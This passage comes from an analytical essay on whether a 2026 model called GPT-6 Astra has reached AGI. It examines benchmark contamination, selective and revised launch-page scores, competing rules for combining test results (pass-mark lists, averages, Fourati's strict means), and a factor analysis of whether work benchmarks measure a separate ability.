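Developers may also train for the test. A developer can have a model generate thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions that pass a check. The model then has practice with the kind of puzzle in the test, even if it has never seen those exact puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this probably happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours without having been told it. The Decoder raises a similar possibility about Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3. If Astra had this kind of practice, its score is weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar job.

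Later models have made the adapter score less informative. The table below combines ARC Prize's figures for Astra with those in its *Results* and the Standard scores in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *Results* doesn't label the harness, but the two provider-adapter figures in *ARC Prize 2026* match those in *Results*.

| Model | Released or listed | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
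| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100.0% |

Models from three companies scored near 100% within about ten weeks, so if such a score were enough for AGI, all three companies would have reached it. Scores on the Standard harness still distinguish the models and reverse the order of the top two. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

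### Old and new test items

A benchmark result can depend heavily on the age of the test items. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% on the original software flaws but 39.0% on those from June to August 2026. Sol's score fell further, from 78.5% to 5.5%.

The scores may have dropped because the models' training data included the older flaws or discussions of them, or because the newer flaws are harder. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has shown that the two sets are equally difficult. It would help to test the models on a third set, of older flaws that match the newer ones in difficulty. If the models did much better on that set than on the newer flaws, exposure during training would be the likely reason.

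The new items make Astra's improvement easier to see. Its score is about 1.3 times Sol's on the old set and seven times Sol's on the new one. The ratio on the old set is smaller partly because no model can score above 100%. But the size of the lead is uncertain. TNW reports that OpenAI raised Sol's score on the new set from 5.5% to 11.5% after launch, using a reasoning level that customers can't buy. With that figure, Astra's score is about 3.4 times Sol's. OpenAI told Fortune that it was looking into reversing the change.

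The 100% shows that one set of problems is now too easy for Astra, but not that Astra can handle every problem of that kind. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the score that makes this clear.

### Two indices

An index combines many tests, so no single benchmark determines the result. Astra scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, barely above Sol's 60.9 and well below Fable 5.1's 65.7. But at its release, Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

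The results behind the Artificial Analysis score are mixed. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge test was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%, and that Astra rated about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on long knowledge-work projects. But it rated lower by about the same amount on a test of economically valuable tasks, and it also did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

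Live Science identifies the test of economically valuable tasks as GDPval-AA v2. Astra scored 80 points lower than Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 39% of direct comparisons, counting ties as half. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score because the result was unflattering, since it may have seen the same weakness in its own tests.

The Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI indices can rank models differently without either being wrong, because they include different tests and combine the results differently. Artificial Analysis averages results from a fixed set of tests that it runs itself. Epoch AI uses results from many benchmarks to jointly estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how able each model is, so a model gets more credit for doing well where others fail. Suppose model A scores 98% in mathematics and 50% in office work,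 while model B scores 88% and 60%. A leads by 78.8 to 76.8 if mathematics has 60% of the weight and office work 40%, but B leads by 68.4 to 64.4 if mathematics has 30% and office work 70%.

Astra fits this pattern, with near-perfect scores in mathematics and weaker results on some practical tasks. Whether it is "the most intelligent model" therefore depends partly on how much the index relies on mathematics. Neither index compares Astra with people.

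### What a developer's selection can show

OpenAI chose which tests to publish. A developer whose model beat its rivals on half of a hundred tests could publish forty and show a lead in every one. OpenAI's selection was less one-sided, since five of its forty rows show a competitor doing better. But thirteen rows have no score for any other company's model, so readers can't tell whether Astra leads there.

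At least nine rows come from tests that OpenAI made and outsiders can't repeat, including tests of design, data science and safe behaviour. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted by TNW, say the accompanying system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" for the hallucination test. They found that it doesn't even give the number of questions. A rate of 4.2% is much less reliable if it comes from 100 questions than from 10,000.

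The page also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", as Fortune (2026) reported. Taking the highest of several runs is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do at its best, but it favours lucky runs. The best setting may also differ from test to test, so the forty scores may not describe any one version that a customer could use. For ARC-AGI-3, for example, the draft that OpenAI sent to reporters had 98.6%, while the published page had 99.9%. ARC Prize's results list the first score for maximum effort and the second for the setting two steps lower.

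Other numbers on the page changed after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered metrics. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Fable 5.1's listed FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Reuel and Hardy call the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to raise the score "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI is more forgiving because scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, but he wants companies to say what they changed.

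OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. That is a fair explanation for small changes in scores, but it also makes small leads less meaningful, including Astra's leads of less than one point on GPQA Diamond and on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Astra's reported scores also vary by source. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, OpenAI's launch page gives Astra 64.6%, while a later rival's table, reported in Hindustan Times, gives it 68.1%.

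Selection and noise matter less for the largest results. The benchmark's owner reported that Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the Standard harness, which is too far above Sol's 7.8% to be luck. A set of benchmarks chosen by the developer can show that a model does certain tasks very well, but not how it would do on the tasks the developer left out.

Paid work and "specialised" benchmarks are also less distinct than TechRepublic suggested, because OpenAI's table includes internal design and data science tasks as well as AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, so the earlier score of 59.3% was probably an average of partial scores too.

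The table has no scores for people, so the launch page's clearest comparison with them is on ARC-AGI-3, where human testers played small puzzle games. EconoTimes (2026) notes that Astra's scores on those games do not show whether it meets the standard of economic work in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

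## Can results from many specialised tests be combined into a verdict?

To reach a judgement about AGI from many test results, someone has to choose a rule for combining them. People have proposed lists of pass marks, averages, formulas in which weak areas count for more, and a looser argument from the range of things AI can do. The same test results can qualify an AI system as AGI under one rule but not another.

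### Lists with pass marks

The simplest rule is to name some tasks in advance, set a mark for each, and require a system to reach all or nearly all of them. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), users of a forecasting site predict when one system will meet four criteria. The criteria go back to Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the same question. The system must be able to:

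- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
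- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The question's author thought a typical college-educated person could do all of this easily. The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This requirement stops a developer from bundling four specialist programs and calling the result general. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the author and two AI experts vote.

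Current models probably reach the marks for pronouns and mathematics, which are modest compared with FrontierMath. But outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets the limit on SAT exams in its training data, because developers rarely publish that data. For the Turing test, the nearest evidence comes from an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.5. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reports that in March 2025, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. There appears to be no published attempt by Astra at *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it might do well, though those games are turn-based and *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time.

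In August 2025 the median forecast for this question was 19 April 2027. On 26 July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions gave 23 August 2028, 16 months later, even though models had improved a great deal in between. One possible reason is that forecasters are predicting when the question will resolve, which could be some time after a system is able to qualify. For the question to resolve, someone has to demonstrate a qualifying system or its developer has to state credibly that it qualifies, and companies gain little from keeping SAT exams out of training data or having a model play an old video game.

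A second Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", has harder criteria that only some people could meet. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, whose first criterion is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio. On Metaculus, the system must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions. It must average 90% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS test on the first attempt.

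Frontier models have probably reached the average mark on MMLU, but the robot task is at best untested for Astra. In March 2026 the estimate was September 2032, according to a copy of the question page in Longterm Wiki. The July list gave October 2032, about four years after the date for the easier criteria. Metaculus once used "artificial general intelligence" for a system that met the easier criteria, so the site's date for "AGI" depends on which set of criteria a reader has in mind.

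*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a December 2024 bet on ten more varied tasks between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

They describe four of the tasks as ones we might expect ordinary adults to do, two as expert work, and four as work at the limits of what the most proficient people can do. The table lists the tasks in their order, which seems to match those groups.

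| Task in the bet | Level | Published evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters without inventions | Ordinary adult | No test apparent |
| Do much the same with a new novel, reading beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | No test apparent |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Ordinary adult | No test apparent |
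| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partial: strong on the small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No test apparent |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, without just joining up existing libraries | Expert | Partial: coding benchmarks with other rules |
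| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Limit of human ability | No test apparent |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Limit of human ability | No test apparent |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Limit of human ability | Partial: helped with a new result on primes |
| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Limit of human ability | Partial: one reported case, described below |

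On this evidence, Astra has not clearly met any of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, quotes Marcus as writing after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. But nobody has shown that Astra fails most of them either. A partial result can also be far from a pass. For the proof task, Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system would have to convert the proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right.

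The judges have broad discretion. They can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would take modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Some tailoring to each task is acceptable, but ten completely separate systems are not. The bet therefore avoids the Metaculus problem, where a question can stay open because nobody has tried one item, but its result depends more on the judges' opinion.

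Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had helped write a less demanding definition before he "shifted" the debate to this list. The complaint about timing is unfair, since the bet is ten months older than that definition, but the complaint about difficulty is stronger. A person who could do all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, and none of the others, would score six out of ten and lose the bet for Brundage. A minimum of eight for general intelligence would therefore exclude almost everybody. Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight would be strong evidence, so a lower score doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

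### An average over ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the milder definition, in which AGI is AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper has more than thirty authors, including Marcus. Its list of abilities adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on ability tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most of the main IQ tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it.

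Hendrycks and colleagues score a system out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities and add up the scores. They count a system that scores 100 as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
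| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
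| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These totals are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra had no official score. The definition is a list of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone may apply it and publish an estimate. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but it also means two graders could reach different totals.

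Astra's most famous results could add little to GPT-5's total. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath would add nothing. Puzzles like those in ARC-AGI test on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was missing only three points. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Walsh similarly describes ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of one specific part of AGI. Other abilities account for 40 of the 43 points GPT-5 was missing. Astra may well have improved on those too, but FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 don't measure them.

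The largest gap was in long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Developers often work around this by putting everything a model might need into one long conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strong working memory to hide the lack of long-term memory. They think the approach fails when a task requires context built up over days or weeks. They take a similar view of search tools that make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

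People use notebooks and search engines too, and aren't marked down for it. Clients may not care whether an AI bookkeeper's accurate notes about them are stored inside the model, so we should probably count the notes when we judge its work. But if the claim is that the model itself has the range of abilities of an educated adult, it seems reasonable to test it without such aids, or at least to report results with and without them, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses.

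Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights for the abilities to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights within each ability also matter. Speech recognition is worth four points, while adapting to an unstated rule is worth one. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses a different generality score based on the same theory of human abilities. It keeps only five areas and gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. A model with perfect reasoning and language but no body could score at most 50% on that measure, but could score 100% under *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out motor skills and touch. The two scores have different purposes, but they show how much the choice of areas and weights can affect the result.

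Aguilera Briones nevertheless rates this kind of definition highly for breadth, because psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't quietly drop memory after a bad result. But he points out that the ten abilities cover many areas without requiring transfer to unfamiliar conditions. He also says that the people who adapt the tests and choose the weights should disclose those decisions.

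The list also reflects what people value at a given time. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that knowing many facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet. People now put more value on fluid reasoning, the ability to reason on the spot. The average gives general knowledge and fluid reasoning equal weight, but someone scoring AI in another century might have weighted them differently.

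A high total would not settle the Charter question, because Hendrycks and colleagues define human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and say their score doesn't directly predict automation. They also warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

### When weak abilities count for more

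In an ordinary average, a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point lost in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects that assumption. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, in the same way that one bad component can limit a whole machine. His measure uses a family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

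Here s₁ to s_n are the scores for n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, M_p is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. His final measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

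If a system scores 100 on eight abilities and 10 on the other two, its arithmetic mean is (8 × 100 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 82. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 100⁸ × 10², or about 63. If a second system scores 70 on all ten, both means are 70.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system | What the rule assumes about generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 70 | Strength anywhere makes up for weakness elsewhere |
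| Geometric mean | 63 | 70 | Halving any ability does equal damage, so an ability near zero is ruinous |
| Harmonic mean | 36 | 70 | The weakest abilities largely decide the result |
| Minimum | 10 | 70 | A system is only as general as its weakest ability |
| Fourati's average over p | 61 | 70 | No one degree of compensation is right |

The uneven system leads on the arithmetic mean but trails under every other rule. Anyone who would rather hire the even system for an unpredictable job has a reason to prefer one of the stricter rules. Someone who could give work in the two weak areas to a colleague might reasonably choose the uneven system.

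Fourati applied his measure to the GPT scores and got 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (The 58% is one point above the total in the table of abilities.) He also simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except for a rise from 0% to 30% in long-term memory storage. This change adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16% to roughly 55%, so under a strict rule a modest improvement in one ability can look like an enormous step towards AGI.

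Zeros also cause a technical problem, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a floor of 0.000001. His 16% for GPT-5 fits scores written as fractions of 1. If the scores run from 0 to 100, as in his definition, the same floor gives about 10%, so the choice of scale alone changes the result by about six points.

A low score may also mean that the test was hard. Fourati's second example combines 17 ordinary benchmarks, including MathArena Apex, a set of challenging contest problems on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. The harmonic mean of GPT-5.1's 17 scores is about 11%. Removing MathArena Apex raises it to about 28%, but raises the arithmetic mean only from 58% to 62%. Most educated adults would presumably do badly on the MathArena Apex problems too. A rule that gives the lowest score so much influence makes sense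 only if the scores are relative to what people can do, as they are in *A Definition of AGI* but generally aren't in benchmark tables.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. By the same reasoning, Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 would suggest that its abilities are now fairly well balanced, which nobody has shown.

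A harder problem for the strict rules is that they misjudge some people. A deaf adult might score nothing for auditory processing. The minimum rule and the plain geometric mean would then both put her general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. Even with Fourati's floor, perfect scores on the other nine abilities would give her a geometric mean of at most about 25%. Fourati could answer that only *essential* abilities should count, and that hearing is less essential than memory or reasoning. That seems right, but the verdict then depends largely on which abilities are listed as essential, and that choice needs its own justification. He partly accepts this point, writing that no aggregate means much as "progress toward AGI" unless its tests cover all the essential faculties. He also recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside his own measure, because no single number captures general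 intelligence.

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, "Levels of AGI", rates breadth (whether a system is narrow or general) separately from depth (how well it performs), rather than producing one number. The levels of depth are "emerging", "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman". Agüera y Arcas draws the same distinction, which avoids treating an outstanding result in one field as a step towards breadth.

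A general system still has to reach a given level on most cognitive tasks, so someone has to decide what counts as most. If the ten abilities in the invented example each stood for a tenth of cognitive tasks, and a score of 100 meant expert performance, the uneven system would pass as expert despite its two near-failures. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reports that by 2026 Google DeepMind had also published a taxonomy of ten cognitive domains and announced a $200,000 hackathon for evaluations. A taxonomy can show which areas lack good tests, but it doesn't settle how weak a general system may be in one area.

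### Breadth without a fixed list

Perhaps we don't need a formula to combine the results. People usually recognise general intelligence in one another without a test, by noticing that someone can cope with many different things. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. The comment was published seven months before Astra's release and concludes that AI already has general intelligence "by reasonable standards".

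Besides GPT-4.5's Turing test result, Chen and colleagues cite gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, work with leading mathematicians on proofs, scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed, and readers' preference for literary texts by language models over those by human experts. No single result is decisive, but they argue that a narrow system couldn't do so many different things, and that critics often demand more of AI than they would of a person. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues ask for fair comparisons that don't assume intelligence must take a human form.

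They have a point about double standards. Few people could write a publishable proof, yet nobody says the rest lack general intelligence. The deaf adult in the earlier example also shows that someone can lack one ability and still have general intelligence. An argument from breadth fits both cases better than a strict formula does.

A verdict based on a list of successes is weak because nobody has said in advance what would count against it. The list can grow with each new model, but there is no set way to count failures, such as GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. Successes can also be misleading. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. A long list guards against some shortcuts, because the same trick is unlikely to work on proofs, conversation and fiction, but all three draw on abilities that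 language models get from enormous amounts of text. Failures can be misleading too, since a test-taker may have the ability being tested but fail because the procedure is unfamiliar.

Critics have also questioned the comparison with people. We infer intelligence from someone's behaviour partly because we assume that a mind like our own produced it. Engineers built language models and trained them to predict text, so the same answer may come from a very different process. This objection is serious if general intelligence means having a certain kind of mind, but it matters much less for definitions based on what a system can do, including the Charter's.

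The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) disputes some details but mainly raises a more basic objection, to the question Chen and colleagues ask. They begin with general intelligence and slip into talking about *artificial general intelligence*, as though it simply meant general intelligence in a machine. In ordinary use, AGI has other meanings, including OpenAI's economic one. A reader could accept, as Agüera y Arcas does, that current models have some degree of general intelligence and still deny that they are AGI in the Charter's sense.

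Todd reaches that kind of conclusion in *Do we already have AGI?*. He finds that AI clearly doesn't yet meet a definition under which employers would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job, and he regards current systems as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He disagrees with people who say the raw intelligence is already there and lacks only the right software around it. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that if the necessary software doesn't exist yet, neither does AGI. He wrote when Claude Opus 4.6 was current, so some of the gaps may have closed since, but the argument about unfinished software applies to any model.

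### Results from different models

Chen and colleagues draw their evidence from several models, which is acceptable for a claim about AI in general but not enough for Brockman's claim about Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and finds no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

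The society's table gives no result for Astra on Turing's imitation game and refers instead to "prior GPT evidence". The entry is the same for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. The society has results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and several other benchmarks, but notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

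Some of the older proposals are hard to apply to a model without a body. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and the Robot Student Test requires it to take university courses as a student does. Nilsson's Employment Test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do, comes closest to the Charter, and Astra's scores on work benchmarks cover only part of it. Untested items don't count as failures, but the evidence falls well short of showing that Astra has passed the proposed tests of AGI.

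Filling gaps in one model's results with results from other models would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose three models take the same nine tests and each passes a different three. Their pooled results would include a pass on every test, although each model failed six. Metaculus's requirement for a unified system excludes this kind of pooling. Brundage and Marcus rule out the extreme case of ten separate systems and let their judges consider how general the successful systems are.

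OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, is a real example. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution. AGI Society reports that, according to the company, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then helped to put it into a formal language and verify it. Independent mathematicians still had to examine it. If the proof holds, the discovery is evidence about the internal model. The formalisation is evidence about Astra and is relevant to the last task in the Marcus and Brundage bet, but it covers one proof rather than twenty.

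A newer model can often do whatever its predecessors could, but Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, on several practical tests. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's results may therefore need repeating with Astra, and we can't assume that GPT-4.5's Turing test result applies to it.

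## Do work benchmarks measure something other benchmarks miss?

OpenAI's omission of GDPval matters less if readers can work out the missing score from the published ones. A model that leads on science questions and coding may well lead on office work too, in which case a separate work benchmark would add little. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested this idea on leaderboard scores and got different answers from two standard methods.

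### Construct validity and factors

A *construct* is something people care about but can't measure directly, such as mathematical ability or skill at office work. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics to explain its two classic requirements. *Convergent validity* means that models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on another. *Discriminant validity* means that the two sets of mathematics scores agree more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If the mathematics scores agree just as closely with the geography scores, the mathematics benchmarks may only measure a general skill at taking tests.

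Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Hua and colleagues follow the measurement theorist Samuel Messick, who held that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. A GDPval score could therefore be good evidence that one model is better than another but poor evidence that either could replace an analyst.

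Factor analysis is a way of checking whether a few hidden quantities, called *factors*, could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. With a single factor, a model's score on benchmark i is

score_i = λ_i × g + e_i

Here g is the model's level on the factor, λ_i (the *loading*) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and e_i is whatever is specific to the benchmark, including noise. If every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings.

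Suppose GDPval has a loading of 0.9 on g, and a banking test and a physics test each have a loading of 0.8. GDPval should then correlate at 0.72 with both. If the correlation is 0.72 with physics but 0.90 with banking, the two work tests share something that g doesn't explain, which is a reason to add a second factor.

### One ability or several?

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models that closed to new entries in March 2025. The models had been scored on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, on topics from logical deduction to sarcasm. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the *common variance*, the variation that the tests share. That factor also rose with model size, measured by the number of parameters, which explained about 47% of its variation (R² = 0.474).

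Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability is best explained as a stand-in for size. This seems too strong, because removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between puzzle sets only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Also, when Kearns put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near the extremes, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance. This happened even when the analysis included no information about size. The number of abilities an analyst finds therefore depends partly on how the scores are expressed.

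Other studies also find that models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounts for 90% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks, though across only 19 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well, but it also cites Burnham's analysis, which found a second dimension, "Claudiness". Models high on this dimension are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are. A real second dimension therefore need not reflect a difference between paid work and exams.

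### What Zhu measured

Zhu saved a copy of Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and the 421 configurations that had scores on enough of them. Only 96 of these had all 12 scores, because Artificial Analysis had run three of the work tests on far fewer models. The main results are based on those 96.

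Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic:

- GDPval
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which sets tasks in a computer's command line
- τ³-Banking, which tests multistep banking procedures
- τ²-Bench, in which a model uses tools to help a simulated customer

The other eight cover areas such as science questions, physics research, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. GPT-6 Astra came out two months after the snapshot, so none of its scores are in the data.

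The GDPval column shows Artificial Analysis' Elo ratings, which compare models with one another, not with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes the current version, in which models have web access and a command line. If the July version worked the same way, GDPval and Terminal-Bench may agree partly because skill with a command line raises scores on both.

Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis. One had two parts, so the table has five rows.

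| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505 | Supported |
| Adjusting for release date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | Loadings of at least 0.40 on a factor that passes the counting rule, and higher there than elsewhere | Only one factor passes the rule | Failed |
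| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Error falls by 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported with linear methods |

According to the file records on Zhu's own system, the plan came 59 minutes before the download. Zhu acknowledges that these records are weaker evidence than a public registry's timestamp.

### No separate factor for work

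The 12 benchmarks rise and fall together closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the strength of each possible factor with what random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79. The second had 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks could not form one of their own. (The 74.5% comes from an analysis with three factors, since a lone factor would carry 100% by definition.)

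Zhu also forced a three-factor solution, but the extra factor didn't separate paid work neatly from everything else. Although all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on that factor after an adjustment for release date, other tests also loaded heavily on it. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises invented answers, had a loading of 0.69, higher than either τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50). Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu's plan had grouped with the economic benchmarks but the final study counted as scientific coding, had a loading of 0.82.

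Benchmark scores may also move together because newer models are better at everything, even if the abilities behind the scores are distinct. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary among children of different ages because both increase as children grow. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a companion study by Zhu, reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models, but its scores were too sparse to show whether capability has one dimension or several.

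Zhu dealt with this by estimating how each benchmark's scores rise with release date and analysing what was left. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that the plan required. Zhu counts this as a failure, but it is weak evidence. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data fit no drop at all about as well as a very large one. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points and would have passed. Zhu also acknowledges that the 15-point threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results. Finally, the adjustment removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing.

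### A small gain in prediction

Zhu also hid one economic benchmark and predicted its scores from the remaining 11. The simplest prediction used each model's average score on those 11. A more complex one used three factors that Zhu estimated from the same tests. In each round, Zhu fitted the predictions on four-fifths of the configurations and checked them on the rest.

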